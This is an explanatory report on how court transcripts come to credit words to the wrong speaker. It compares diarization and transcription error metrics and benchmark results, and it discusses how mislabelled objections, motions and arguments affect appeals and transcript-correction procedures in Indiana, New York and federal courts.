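The motion may have been credited to the judge because of where the lawyer stood. Lawyers often make motions at the bench, out of the jury's hearing, and the judge's microphone picks them up. A program or typist that named speakers by audio channel would have labeled such a motion THE COURT. The footnote doesn't record where the lawyer was standing.

A long speech by one person gives the software enough material for a reliable voice profile, so the difficulty of matching a two-second clip can't explain a mislabeled closing argument. A naming error can, since one wrong choice mislabels the entire speech. This could happen easily if the recording restarted after a break and the software gave the voices new numbers. Diarization could still be at fault if the program reused slots. For example, after the judge invites the prosecutor to begin and stops speaking, the program could assign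 the prosecutor's voice to the slot already named THE COURT.

A typist could have miscredited the closing argument and the motion just by forgetting to enter a new speaker label. For example, if the typist forgot one after the judge said that the State may proceed, the argument would continue under the judge's label. The objection credited to the bailiff is harder to explain this way, because someone had to enter the bailiff's label. A typist could have done so by hitting the wrong shortcut key or entering the wrong speaker code.

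Simple Justice describes court reporters' mistakes as mostly very minor and easy to correct, which would make a human cause less likely. That is one lawyer's recollection of reporters in general, and it may not hold for an outside typist working from a recording on a deadline.

Clean-up by a language model is the weakest explanation. Such a model reassigns words to speakers based on meaning, and these labels are absurd given what the words mean. It would be more likely to correct a label that credited a bailiff with an objection than to introduce one. It could still cause errors by deleting text, as the untrained models did in the tests by Wang and colleagues. If it deleted the prosecutor's label along with a line or two, the result would look the same as a typist's omission.

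The other errors listed in the footnote don't settle whether software was responsible. Speech-to-text often gets unfamiliar names wrong, but so do typists. The typos could be better evidence, because speech-to-text usually produces real words in the wrong place, while typists also produce misspellings that aren't words. But stenography software can also turn a mistaken stroke into the wrong real word. The judges saw the typos and outside commentators have not, so the court may have had better grounds for its inference than appear in the footnote.

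A software draft that nobody checked against the recording would explain every error on the court's list, and the bailiff's label slightly favors that explanation. Language Log says a speech-to-text draft was "almost certainly" the source. That is too confident, since a typist who skipped two labels and mistyped a third would have left the same three errors.

### What evidence would decide it

The courtroom recording that Indiana requires would show who spoke, where they stood and whether anyone talked over them. If the prosecutor gave the closing argument alone and close to a microphone, it is hard to believe that two similar voices were simply mixed up. But the recording can't show who or what typed the page.

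An early draft that still had the numbered speakers would help show where the error arose. If the judge and the prosecutor shared a number during the closing argument, the error arose in diarization. If they had different numbers and both became THE COURT, it arose when the speakers were named. If the draft had the right name, a person or a clean-up program introduced the error later.

Without a draft, the surrounding pages of the transcript could help narrow down the cause. A naming error should affect everything that voice said in the same recording. Diarization errors tend to recur where the same people interrupt one another, while a typing slip is more likely to be isolated.

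Software logs could show which program ran, how many speakers it allowed for and whether a language model edited the text. An edit history might show whether the reporter corrected any labels before certifying the transcript. If the reporter used stenography and the original notes have the code for the bailiff at the objection, then the reporter made that error in the courtroom and diarization software did not cause it.

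Running the recording through the same program again would give only limited evidence of what the first run produced, because the output can vary. VibeVoice-ASR, for example, makes small random changes to the audio data before its language model processes them, and the HINTT comparison notes that a different random starting value can change the text. Even if a second run labeled the closing argument correctly, the first could have put it under the judge's name.

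## How often does transcription software mistake the speaker?

The published test closest to a trial used four hearings of the Supreme Court of India. Software put between 5 and 40 percent of the words under the wrong speaker, depending on the program. Tests on courtroom audio are rare, and there appear to be none on American trials or depositions. The usual scores measure how well software keeps voices apart but not whether it gives each voice the right name, so a transcript can score perfectly and still have a prosecutor's words under THE COURT.

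### Three error rates

Researchers test transcription software on recordings for which people have already written down who said what. A scoring program compares the software's output with this reference. The most common measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. The formula doesn't include speaker labels, and it counts every word equally, whatever the word means. *Who Spoke What When?* (Tawara, Cornell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that turns "it is lovely" into "it is not". One word in three is wrong, so the WER is 33 percent, the same as if the software had written "it was lovely". A low WER therefore doesn't rule out typos that change the meaning of testimony, like those the Indiana court listed.

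The diarization error rate (DER) measures time instead of words:

DER = (missed speech + false alarms + speaker confusion) / total speech time

The formula for diarization error rate, from audEERING's *audmetric.diarization_error_rate*, the manual page for a scoring program, adds three kinds of error. Missed speech is talk that the software didn't detect, a false alarm is silence or noise that it labeled as talk, and speaker confusion is speech that it assigned to the wrong speaker. Only speaker confusion is misattribution, but many published results give only the total.

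A newer measure, cpWER, checks words and speakers together. The letters "cp" stand for "concatenated minimum-permutation". Von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025), in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition*, describe the steps. The scoring program joins everything that each person said into one long text, and does the same with everything under each of the software's labels. It tries every way of pairing people with labels, one to one, and counts the word errors within each pair. The pairing with the fewest errors gives the score:

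cpWER = (lowest possible total of S + D + I across all pairs) / N

A misattributed word usually counts as two errors, a missing word for the person who said it and an extra word for someone else. Because cpWER counts both wrong words and wrong speakers, von Neumann and colleagues also calculate what the score would be if every speaker label were right. The difference shows how much of the error comes from wrong speaker labels.

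DER is the hardest of these measures to interpret because it depends heavily on timing. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) tested five diarization programs on 196.6 hours of audio and found that missed speech was the most common error. The missed speech was mostly in stretches of about a third of a second at the start or end of a turn, which would rarely put a word under the wrong name. Some studies ignore errors within a quarter of a second of each boundary and others count them, so their DERs are not directly comparable.

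The way a transcript is scored can greatly change the result. AssemblyAI, a transcription company, scored one transcript in two ways. The DER was 51.5 percent when it treated pauses of up to three seconds as part of a speaker's turn, and 0.3 percent when it split the turns at every quarter-second pause. AssemblyAI has a commercial interest in how customers compare its product with others, but another company's results support the same point. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* compares five commercial services on 129 office meetings. ElevenLabs had the highest DER (44.13 percent) but the lowest cpWER (33.57 percent).

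### A closing argument and an objection

Suppose a trial contains six hours of speech at 150 words a minute, and the software gets every word right but makes two mistakes about speakers. It puts the prosecutor's 20-minute closing argument under the judge's label, and it credits Mr. Ortiz's two-second "Objection, hearsay" to Mr. Lane. Everyone speaks enough during the rest of the trial for the scoring program to pair the labels with the right people.

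| Mistake | Added to WER | Added to DER | Added to cpWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing argument under the judge's label | 0 | 5.6 points | 11.1 points |
| Objection under another lawyer's label | 0 | 0.01 points | 0.007 points |

The closing argument takes up 20 of 360 minutes, or 5.6 percent of the speech. cpWER counts each of its 3,000 words as two errors, making 6,000 errors against 54,000 words spoken. The objection takes up 2 of 21,600 seconds and produces four word errors.

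The mislabeled closing argument adds 600 times as much to DER as the mislabeled objection, so a program could credit every objection in a trial to the wrong lawyer and still have an excellent DER. A court might consider the mislabeled objection worse, since an appeal can depend on who objected, while nobody is likely to believe that the judge urged the jury to convict.

Counting turns instead of seconds would give these mistakes equal weight. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) uses a similar measure, counting segments. In one set of medical counseling sessions, 16.1 percent of the segments had the wrong speaker. That figure can't be carried over to a trial, but it shows that software can confuse speakers even in an ordinary consultation.

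### Perfect scores and wrong names

A label such as "speaker 1" is neither right nor wrong until someone connects it with a person. Before calculating DER or cpWER, the scoring program matches labels to people in whatever way gives the software the best score. This is reasonable for testing whether software can tell voices apart, but it can hide the errors that matter to someone reading a finished transcript, such as a speaker labeled with the wrong person's name.

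Mr. Lane says nothing on the invented page where Mr. Ortiz's objection appears under MR. LANE. If someone scored that page alone and treated the Q lines as Ms. Hale's, the most favorable match would pair the label MR. LANE with Mr. Ortiz, and both DER and cpWER would be zero. The objection would count as an error only if Mr. Lane spoke enough elsewhere in the recording for the label to be matched to him.

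This can also happen with a long speech. Suppose a recording starts after a break and contains 20 minutes of closing argument and one minute of the judge. The software separates the two voices perfectly, but then a person swaps their names. The whole argument appears under THE COURT, as it did in *Williams*, but DER and cpWER are again zero.

audEERING's *audmetric.identification_error_rate* describes a measure that would catch this. It uses the same formula as DER but skips the favorable matching, so the software's labels have to be the correct ones. The recording with the swapped names would score 100 percent. The main tests of meeting transcription use DER and cpWER instead, partly because the software they test doesn't try to name anyone.

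*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* uses a stricter score that matches speaker labels to people once for a whole collection of recordings. On two dinner parties cut into five-minute pieces, ElevenLabs had a cpWER of 44.25 percent when the scoring program matched speakers afresh in each piece, and 74.22 percent when each person had to keep one identity, assigned by a separate voice-matching program. The rate for ThyVoice, a product from the company that ran the test, rose only from 53.76 to 55.24 percent. But even this stricter score would be perfect if the only mistake was swapping the judge's and the prosecutor's names in every recording of a trial.

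### Courtroom recordings

Menon and colleagues, whose employer Adalat AI has its own speech-to-text model, tested software on the four Indian hearings. Three of the hearings lasted about five hours and one lasted 18 minutes. People spoke Indian English with some Hindi. The researchers used the same speech-to-text model throughout and changed only the source of the speaker turns:

| Source of the speaker turns | DER | cpWER | Words under the wrong speaker |
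|---|---|---|---|
| Live program with four speaker slots | 51.9% | 82.7% | 40.1% |
| Same program with added speaker tracking | 24.9% | 24.4% | 5.1% |
| DiariZen, which processes the whole recording at once | 35.7% | 35.6% | 11.1% |
| Turns marked by people | n/a | 15.9% | 0.9% |

When people marked the turns, most of the remaining errors were wrong words. The four-slot program raised cpWER by almost 67 points above that level because it kept reusing its slots for new speakers. The tracking that Menon and colleagues added removed most of that increase. The remaining 5.1 percent would still mean about 2,750 misattributed words in a six-hour trial.

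More tracking raised the DER from 25.3 to 30.0 percent in the one hearing with only five speakers. The test is small, and the people who ran it had developed the tracking method. Supreme Court hearings consist of legal argument, so the results don't show how accurate the software would be with witnesses and quick questions and answers.

Software has done far better on US Supreme Court arguments than on meetings. In *Exploring Speaker Diarization with Mixture of Experts* (2025), the lowest diarization error rate was 2.75 percent on the court recordings, compared with 26.49 percent on meetings. Both sets come from DIHARD III, a public test collection. The court recordings were unusually easy. According to *Robust Acoustic Domain Identification with its Application to Speaker Diarization* (2022), they date from the court's 2001 term, and each has five to ten speakers, who controlled their own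 table microphones.

The test also gave the software help that it wouldn't get in practice. Each excerpt lasted only 5 to 10 minutes and came with marks showing where there was speech. *The Third DIHARD Diarization Challenge* (Ryant, Singh and colleagues, 2020) found that courtroom DER rose substantially for every program that had to find the speech itself. An earlier attempt on the same court's audio, *Diarization of Legal Proceedings* (2021), tried to identify only the justices and put all the lawyers under one label, but it still had occasional trouble with short segments.

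The nearest thing to a large test of role labels is probably a study of city council meetings. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) used pyannote to separate the voices and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide from the sound whether each speaker was an official or a member of the public. The labels were correct for 87.7 percent of 1,761 speakers in five cities. About 61 percent of those speakers were officials, so a program that labeled everyone an official would have scored about 61 percent.

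A trial would be harder for the software because it would have to choose among a judge, two or more lawyers, a series of witnesses and a bailiff. The council figure also counts people rather than words, so an error about a council member who spoke for an hour counts the same as an error about a resident who spoke for a minute.

### Meetings, interviews and dinner parties

Most recent tests use other kinds of conversation. Polok, Klement and colleagues (2026), in *Pandemonium*, report cpWERs from November 2026 that are among the lowest so far for recordings from a single distant microphone:

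| Recordings | Speakers | Software finds the turns | Perfect turns supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer 6, interviews | 2 | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| AMI, business meetings | Usually 4 | 16.8% | 13.4% |
| NOTSOFAR, office meetings | 3–7 | 22.4% | 14.1% |
| DiPCo, dinner parties | 4 | 27.4% | 22.4% |

The difference between the last two columns shows how much error imperfect diarization adds, which is less than one point for interviews and more than eight points for office meetings. Additional microphones help. When Polok and colleagues transcribed each distant microphone separately and merged the results, cpWER fell to 19.0 percent for the office meetings and 24.8 percent for the dinner parties. A courtroom with several audio channels might benefit in the same way.

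Overlapping speech seems to matter more than the number of speakers. On the NOTSOFAR meetings, Tawara and colleagues found that about 90 percent of the errors fell in segments where people talked over one another. DiCoW, the most accurate single-microphone system they tested, had an error rate of 29.0 percent in those segments and 7.8 percent elsewhere. Lanzendörfer and colleagues' results fit this pattern. PyannoteAI, a commercial service, was the most accurate overall, with a DER of 11.2 percent. Its DER was lower on recordings with five or more speakers (6.6 percent) than on recordings with two (9.9 percent). Many of the large-group recordings came from television and press events, where overlap was rare, while most of the two-person recordings were phone calls, where speakers interrupted each other more.

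A trial may resemble a press event more than an office meeting, since its many speakers mostly take turns. If so, meeting benchmarks overstate how often software would confuse speakers during ordinary testimony. They are a better guide to objections and arguments between lawyers, where people interrupt each other.

Accuracy also varies greatly between programs. Tawara and colleagues asked Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, for transcripts with speaker labels and times. Its cpWER was 39.1 percent on the office meetings, compared with 23.2 percent for DiCoW. On the two-person interviews, its cpWER was 58.3 percent, compared with 14.5 percent for DiCoW. Google has since released newer models, which may do better. Voxtral Mini Transcribe v2, a specialized transcription model, labeled more than 50 speakers in some recordings of four-person dinners.

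A buyer can't judge these differences from WER. On the office meetings in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, AssemblyAI and Deepgram had almost the same WER, 31.94 and 31.68 percent. Their cpWERs were 37.24 and 55.14 percent. They transcribed the words about equally accurately, but Deepgram was much worse at identifying who had said them. The company behind the comparison sells a competing product. About 30 percent of the speech in these meetings overlapped, so all the figures are higher than they would be for one person dictating.

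Vendors' own descriptions are less informative. Speechmatics advertises legal transcripts with speaker labels that are "ready for attorney review", which is a sales claim. It also advises, sensibly, that no single word error rate (WER) is acceptable for all legal transcription, but WER does not measure how often the speaker labels are wrong.

### Accent, language and noise

Speech-to-text is less accurate for some speakers than for others. An older ABA Journal article on court reporting cited research showing bias in speech-to-text accuracy. Liu and colleagues, who classified council speakers from sound without transcribing them, note a documented bias against nonstandard dialects. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley) tests software on interviews in the Punjabi English of Bradford, England, because its performance in police settings has been little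 studied. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies people with aphasia, a language impairment, and lists court reporting among the settings where errors carry high stakes.

These works are about wrong words. Software could get a witness's words wrong without crediting them to the wrong speaker, and vice versa. It is hard to find published measurements of whether software also credits words to the wrong speaker more often when the speaker has a certain accent.

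There is more evidence on differences between languages. In Lanzendörfer and colleagues' tests, PyannoteAI's DER was 6.6 percent for English and 14.3 percent for Spanish. The type of recording may account for some of that gap, because the Spanish recordings were all telephone calls, while the English ones included meetings and broadcasts.

Polok and colleagues found that a version of DiCoW trained mainly on English had a cpWER of 39.3 percent on a set of Mandarin meetings, even with perfect speaker turns. A version trained on conversations in many languages and then on real meetings, including Mandarin ones, reached 19.3 percent. The score on English office meetings barely changed, from 15.5 to 15.8 percent. Much of the original gap between the Mandarin and English scores therefore came from the training data. The software could also make more errors on accents that are rare in its training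 data, but the experiment didn't test accents.

Noise affects words and speaker labels to different degrees in different programs. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* added room noise, muffled voices, and sounds such as typing and closing doors to the office meetings. ElevenLabs's WER rose by 5.4 points and its cpWER by 10. Since cpWER counts misattributed words twice, the extra 4.6 points suggest that noise moved roughly another 2 percent of the words to the wrong speaker. Deepgram's WER and cpWER both rose by about 19 points, so its added errors were mostly in the words themselves.

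### How accurate are people?

There appears to be no published test of how often court reporters or typists credit words to the wrong speaker. Without one, nobody can show whether software does this more or less often than people do. It is unfair to judge software against a human transcript that is assumed to be perfect, because human transcripts have errors too. For example, Menon and colleagues' annotators had to add speech that was missing from the transcripts supplied with the Indian hearings.

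For an earlier DIHARD challenge, the organizers wanted annotators to mark the start and end of each speaking turn to within a hundredth of a second. Ryant and colleagues report that many couldn't do it even after extensive training. The others typically needed more than 15 hours for each hour of audio, and sometimes more than 30. A court transcript needs far less precise timing, so a transcriber's job is easier in that respect.

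Liu and colleagues tested something closer to speaker naming in their council study. Three research assistants listened to clips of each speaker and labeled the person as an official or a member of the public. Their agreement averaged 0.723 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers discarded one round of labels because the assistants agreed too little. The software agreed with the assistants' majority label about as well as the assistants agreed with one another.

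The assistants were in roughly the position of a typist who was not at the trial. A reporter in the courtroom would presumably make fewer mistakes. To measure how often typists or reporters mistake the speaker, someone would have to compare certified transcripts with the courtroom audio and count the wrong labels turn by turn. Indiana has the material for such a study, since its courts have had to record trials since 2024.

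## When can a wrong speaker label change a case?

A wrong speaker label can change an appeal if the legal question depends on who spoke and the wrong name looks plausible. The three labels in *Williams* looked absurd, so the appeals judges noticed them and worked around them. A less obvious version of each error could make a defendant lose a good argument or create a false one.

### An objection, a motion and a closing argument

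An appeals court normally considers a complaint about a trial only if the party raised it at the time, when the trial judge could still fix the problem. Lawyers call this preserving the issue. The Indiana Lawyer's *April 30, 2026* (2026) summarizes a murder appeal, *Billingsley v. State*. The defendant wanted to challenge the trial judge's decision to blame him for delays, but the Court of Appeals of Indiana held that he had lost the right to do so by not objecting in time. Courts can still correct an unpreserved error if it is grave enough, but that standard is much harder to meet.

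The mislabeled objection in *Williams* still counted because the judges credited it to the defense anyway. In the invented trial with two defendants, labeling Mr. Ortiz's hearsay objection as Mr. Lane's is more dangerous, because the prosecution could argue on appeal that Mr. Ortiz's client never objected. New York Appellate Digest's *The Stenographer Deliberately Failed To Transcribe Portions Of The Trial Testimony* (2026) lists a related ruling in which New York's highest court treated objections as unpreserved partly because a lawyer had not specifically joined in one by co-counsel. Under such a rule, whether Mr. Ortiz's client may challenge the hearsay could depend on the label alone, and Mr. Lane's client would gain an objection that Mr. Lane never made.

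If a transcript credits a lawyer's motion to the judge, the judge can appear to have acted unprompted. For example, if the prosecutor asked to exclude a defense witness but the transcript attributes the request to the judge, an appeal lawyer might argue in good faith that the judge was doing the prosecutor's job.

The effect is different if the defense made the motion. When a defense lawyer asks for a mistrial and the transcript credits the request to the judge, the transcript shows no defense request, so the defendant may be unable to challenge the judge's refusal. If the court guessed wrong about who made the motion in *Williams*, the label might have hidden a request that Williams needed for his appeal.

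A judge who urged the jury to convict would not be neutral, as a fair trial requires. A single sentence wrongly credited to the judge could mislead a reader about this, though an entire closing argument would be too implausible to do so. If Ms. Hale says "That story makes no sense" and the transcript credits the remark to THE COURT, the judge appears to be giving an opinion of a witness. Judges occasionally make such remarks, so the mistake could support a serious claim of bias.

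A wrong label could also hide a prosecutor's misconduct. In *Ben-Yisrayl v. State* (Shepard, 2001), which the *Williams* footnote quotes, the prosecutor used his closing argument to challenge the defense to explain why anyone would voluntarily confess to a crime he did not commit. The defense asked for a mistrial. On appeal, the Indiana Supreme Court considered whether jurors could have taken the remark as a suggestion to infer guilt from the defendant's silence, and decided that they could not. If the transcript had put the remark under a defense lawyer's name, a new lawyer reading it might never have seen an issue.

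### How a party gets a label corrected

Appeals courts start by assuming the transcript is right. In *Bryan D. Cowan v. State of Indiana* (2009), an unpublished decision, the Court of Appeals wrote that it presumes the original record "needs no modification", and that Cowan had not used the procedure for changing it. Federal law treats a certified transcript as "prima facie correct", meaning correct until someone shows otherwise (Castro, *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 10(e)*, 2026). Castro is a federal prisoner disputing the transcript in his own case, so he has a personal stake in the changes he proposes.

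A party can still challenge a transcript despite the presumption. In *American States Ins. Co. v. State Ex Rel. Jennings* (1972), a lower court acknowledged that the record gave the wrong date for a ruling but held that nobody could question the transcript's truth. The Indiana Supreme Court rejected that view because it had allowed such a correction in an earlier case.

*Rule 32. Correction Or Modification Of Clerk's Record Or Transcript* (2001), part of the Indiana Rules of Appellate Procedure, lets a party who disputes the transcript ask the trial court to resolve the disagreement. The trial court must issue an order that confirms the transcript or corrects it to show what happened. The clerk then sends any corrections to the appeals court in a supplemental transcript titled as corrected. The trial court can do this until the due date of the reply brief, normally the last brief in an appeal.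 After that, the party needs the appeals court's permission.

Federal courts follow a similar procedure under the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure's *FRAP 10. The Record On Appeal*. Both systems have a separate rule for a missing transcript:

| Problem | Indiana | Federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript may be wrong | Rule 32: the trial court confirms or corrects it | Rule 10(e): the trial court settles the dispute; the parties can also agree on a correction, or the appeals court can make one |
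| Part or all of the transcript is missing | Rule 31: a party writes a statement of the evidence, and the other side has 15 days to respond | Rule 10(c): the appellant writes the statement, and the other side has 14 days to respond |

A court can correct a transcript quickly, without a hearing. In *The People v. Jamar Bethune* (2017), New York's highest court upheld a trial judge's decision to do so based on a lawyer's sworn account of a conversation with the court reporter. The appeals judges would have preferred a sworn statement from the reporter but thought the trial judge had acted within his discretion. Their ruling also disposed of Bethune's remaining argument, so correcting a transcript can end an appellant's case as well as help it.

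Two of the three wrong labels in *Williams* credited the judge with someone else's words. This makes the Indiana procedure awkward, because Rule 32 sends the dispute to the trial court, where the judge would presumably decide what the judge had said. The rule for missing transcripts deals with this problem by requiring the judge to file a sworn recollection if the judge's own words are in dispute and the judge refuses to certify a party's version. The appeals court then receives both accounts. Rule 32 has no equivalent. For federal cases, Castro suggests in an August 2026 proposal to the federal rules committee that another judge, a neutral court reporter or a technical expert could compare the transcript with the recording.

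An error in the record can even undo an appeal already decided. In *United States v. Joshua Arriaga*, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit withdrew an opinion it had filed on November 27, 1996, after learning that the record might be wrong about whether the trial judge had imposed the sentence in open court with Arriaga present. The judges sent the case back under Rule 10(e) for the trial court to find out. They could have done the same if a wrong speaker label had misled them about an equally important fact.

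### *Ben-Yisrayl* and the need to show harm

Getting a transcript corrected is much easier than getting a new trial because of its errors. Obadyah Ben-Yisrayl, who was on death row for two murders in Portage, Indiana, asked for a new trial, arguing that his transcript was too poor for a fair appeal.

The first court reporter gave up less than halfway through the transcript, and the second had trouble reading many of the first reporter's stenographic notes. A specialist in record reconstruction came from Washington State to help, and other assistants worked from the notes and from audiotapes of the trial. In October 1994 the Indiana Supreme Court ordered the trial judge, the prosecutor and the defense lawyers to reconstruct what they could. They met for nearly four days, and the judge settled the few passages they could not agree on.

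Ben-Yisrayl later submitted a 61-page list of errors that he said the first appeal had not addressed. Because his life was at stake, two law clerks each read all five thousand pages of the record. They and the justices found many trivial misspellings, but also indecipherable testimony. More seriously, nobody had recorded most of the bench conferences, in which the judge and lawyers talk out of the jury's hearing.

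The court did not require Ben-Yisrayl to prove that his lawyers had objected during unrecorded conferences, and it was willing to give him the benefit of the doubt about what they might have said. But he still had to describe a plausible way the missing words had harmed him. He had not done so, and the court upheld the denial of a new trial.

This concession could help a defendant whose objection appears under the wrong name. If the defense can show that the transcript is unreliable at that point, an Indiana court might excuse the apparent lack of an objection. But the defense would first have to discover the error, because a court has no reason to be lenient when the transcript looks complete.

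Shepard dealt with wrong speaker labels only in a footnote. The record sometimes misidentified a speaker or presented the rest of a question as an answer. Such an error could be serious because a lawyer's questions are not evidence. If a transcript presents the end of a prosecutor's question as testimony, an appeals court could count the prosecutor's suggestion as proof. Shepard dismissed these errors because the right corrections were "apparent", as shown by Ben-Yisrayl's own list, which indicated what had happened.

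That reasoning works for an objection labeled THE BAILIFF but not for one labeled MR. LANE. A list of errors that people noticed can't show whether they missed others. Ben-Yisrayl was also better placed than many appellants to find errors, because one of his lawyers on appeal had helped defend him at trial.

Both sides accepted that a transcript can be bad enough to require a new trial. Due process entitles a defendant to a record that allows meaningful review, but not to a perfect one. Under *Gallagher v. State*, a 1980 decision that Shepard quotes, a new trial is appropriate when there is "no usable transcript".

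According to *Dunbar v. State* (1974), Indiana defendants used to get a new trial if there was no transcript and the parties and the judge could not agree on the evidence. Under the later rule, the appeals court received their conflicting sworn statements instead.

A reconstructed record is more likely to be good enough when the case is simple. The Indiana Court of Appeals (2003) accepted one when it upheld a man's conviction for resisting law enforcement, because the evidence was "relatively straightforward" and mostly undisputed. The judges contrasted this with *Emmons*, an earlier case in which reconstruction was a "Herculean task". A long trial with two defendants and many objections would be closer to *Emmons*.

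### *People v. Meyers*: "blah blah blah"

On May 26, 2026, New York's highest court applied a similar test to a much worse transcript in *The People v. Joseph A. Meyers*. Chief Judge Wilson's opinion blames a human court reporter for the defects and does not mention AI.

David O'Dell died in a fire at his home in February 2016. A jury convicted his neighbor Joseph Meyers of murder, arson and several fraud-related crimes, and the judge sentenced him to 23 years to life. Meyers's appeal lawyer then learned that the trial's main stenographer had repeatedly typed "blah blah blah", "(omitted)" or strings of unreadable characters instead of what people said.

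The transcript also lacked three full days of jury selection, the opening statements, most of the day of closing arguments and jury instructions, and the day of the verdict. Most of the testimony survived, but parts from two days were garbled.

Meyers asked for an immediate reversal and a new trial. The Appellate Division, the state's mid-level appeals court, instead ordered a hearing to reconstruct the record. Over four days, lawyers questioned the trial judge, his law clerk, two court clerks, the prosecutors and Meyers's trial lawyers. The most useful document was probably the trial judge's notes, 124 pages covering each witness's testimony, the objections and the lawyers' speeches. The judge in charge of the hearing sent everything to the Appellate Division without writing a corrected transcript or making findings. That court upheld the convictions in 2025, with one judge dissenting.

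The highest court first considered whether Meyers should have won without a hearing, which would have required him to show that a hearing would be futile. Wilson contrasted his case with *People v. Rivera*, a 1976 decision in which the court ordered a reversal. In *Rivera*, the whole transcript had disappeared, 23 years had passed, and the trial judge was dead. The defendant had amnesia and spoke no English, and no one had properly explained the trial proceedings to him. In *Meyers*, the witnesses were available and the exhibits had survived.

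The court then asked whether the reconstructed record was good enough. New York courts presume that a trial followed the law. To overcome that presumption, a defendant has to identify an issue he could have appealed and show that the defects in the record prevent proper review of it. Meyers did not identify an issue, and argued that too much was missing for anyone to know what the issues were.

Wilson found the transcript "utterly inexcusable" but upheld the convictions "on the unique facts of this case". He wrote that the surviving evidence was overwhelming and included video of Meyers's wife carrying a torch into O'Dell's home. He called the participation of Meyers's trial lawyers "vital", since they would have remembered any serious issue that came up. The judge's notes offered further assurance.

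This answer relies heavily on the memory of the trial lawyers, who may be slow to recall their own mistakes. One of Meyers's trial lawyers had also since joined the district attorney's office that prosecuted him, so the hearing needed a special prosecutor from another county. The court's confidence in the judge's notes is easier to defend, because he wrote them during the trial, before anyone knew the transcript was defective.

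*Meyers* does not bind Indiana courts, but both states require a specific claim of harm. If a defendant cannot get a new trial when several days are missing from the transcript, one wrong speaker label will rarely be enough unless it affects an issue that could have changed the result.

### A plausible name is harder to notice than a gap

The defects in *Meyers* were obvious. A reader who sees "blah, blah" in the middle of a jury instruction knows that words are missing and can often guess the substance from the rest of the sentence. The same is true of many "undecipherable" answers in *Ben-Yisrayl*. One such answer was to a question about whether officers had taken someone to three other locations. The lawyer's next question began "Two more, alright", which made the answer clear enough.

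Even a lawyer who joins a case late can notice a gap in a transcript. In *United States v. Carrazana* (1995), a defendant's new lawyer was the first to point out that the transcript lacked the bench conferences from two days of trial. The reporting company had apparently sent the tapes to the trial court, which had no record of receiving them, and an attempt to reconstruct the conferences failed.

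By contrast, when Mr. Ortiz's objection appears under MR. LANE, nothing on the page looks wrong. Nobody has a reason to ask for a correction, so the transcript is still presumed correct. Mr. Ortiz's client may also fail the test in *Meyers*, because he can't point to a defect he doesn't know about. The client's lawyer may drop the hearsay argument as unpreserved, and the appeals court would never learn that the label had affected the case.

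However, a wrong label is much easier to repair than a gap once someone suspects the error. The transcript has all the words, so the court only has to decide who said them. A recording or a few witnesses could settle that in minutes. Reconstructing the missing days in *Meyers* took a four-day hearing and still recovered only the substance of what people had said.

### Can a new appeal lawyer find the error?

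Scott Greenfield, the criminal defense lawyer who writes Simple Justice, doubts that appeal lawyers can protect their clients from wrong speaker labels. He argues that a lawyer who was not at the trial cannot tell which lines are accurate and may have to ask a trial lawyer "who was just fired and replaced". He adds that many trial lawyers don't remember exactly who said what.

In *Hardy v. United States* (1964), as Shepard summarizes it, the US Supreme Court held that a new lawyer who represents a poor defendant on appeal needs the entire transcript, while a lawyer who also handled the trial is entitled to at least the relevant parts. The decision ensures that the new lawyer gets all the pages, but those pages can still credit words to the wrong speakers.

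Greenfield is too pessimistic about trial lawyers. Lawyers who have been replaced can still testify or sign a statement, and the trial lawyers took part in the reconstructions in both *Ben-Yisrayl* and *Meyers*. He also leaves out the defendant, who sat through the trial and may remember which side's lawyer spoke. But memories fade, and a court may give a convicted defendant's word little weight against a certified transcript.

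Courts don't excuse an appellant just because the trial lawyer has forgotten what happened. In *Marriage of Graddick v. Graddick*, an Indiana civil case, nobody had made a record of the hearing, and the wife argued that her trial lawyer remembered too little to help her write a statement of the evidence. The court said the rule still required a statement from the best available source.

For a recent Indiana trial, the best source for checking who spoke is usually the audio recording. Indiana Courts require this recording, and it must include objections and rulings. Indiana Courts' *Trial Court Recording Equipment Guidance* recommends a continuous timestamp, which makes it easier to find a particular moment. Williams's trial took place after the recording requirement began, so his lawyer should have been able to hear who made the objection credited to the bailiff without relying on anyone's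 memory.

Greenfield's objection therefore holds for a lawyer who has only the transcript, but not for one who can get the recording. Even with the recording, the lawyer has to suspect a particular passage or listen to the whole trial to find a wrong label. The most sensible passages to check are those where the appeal depends on who spoke, such as a ruling the defense apparently did not object to.

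The audio may not exist, even where the rules require it. In *A.S. v. Ind. Dept. of Child Services* (Riley, 2021), faulty equipment failed to record most of a hearing at which a mother lost her parental rights. The parties had to rely on a written statement of the evidence, and the Court of Appeals upheld the result. The Indiana Lawyer's *COA: Destroyed tape doesn't make record silent* describes a man who pleaded guilty to a felony in 1991 and challenged the plea in 2007. The tape of his hearing was gone after ten years, although the rules then required courts to keep felony records for 55.

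Federal defendants can have more trouble getting the audio. If the court uses electronic recording as its official method, the recording is part of the original record. But many federal reporters take shorthand and make a recording only as a personal backup, and Castro acknowledges that federal courts generally reject any public right to those files. Some decisions allow access when there is a concrete reason to doubt the transcript. Castro objects that this can be circular, since a defendant may need the recording to prove the error that would justify releasing it.

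In *United States v. Burton D. Linne* (1986), the trial court refused to let Linne go through the reporter's notes and tapes, but left him free to raise specific errors in the transcript. Someone who remembers the trial might be able to identify such errors, but a new lawyer who hopes to find wrong speaker labels by listening to the tapes could not.

Castro's proposal would let a party ask a court to check the recording without having a copy. The party would have to identify the exact passage, propose a correction, explain why it matters to the appeal and name a source that could settle the question. This would help a defendant who remembers that his lawyer objected, but it would do little for a lawyer who has no reason to doubt the transcript.

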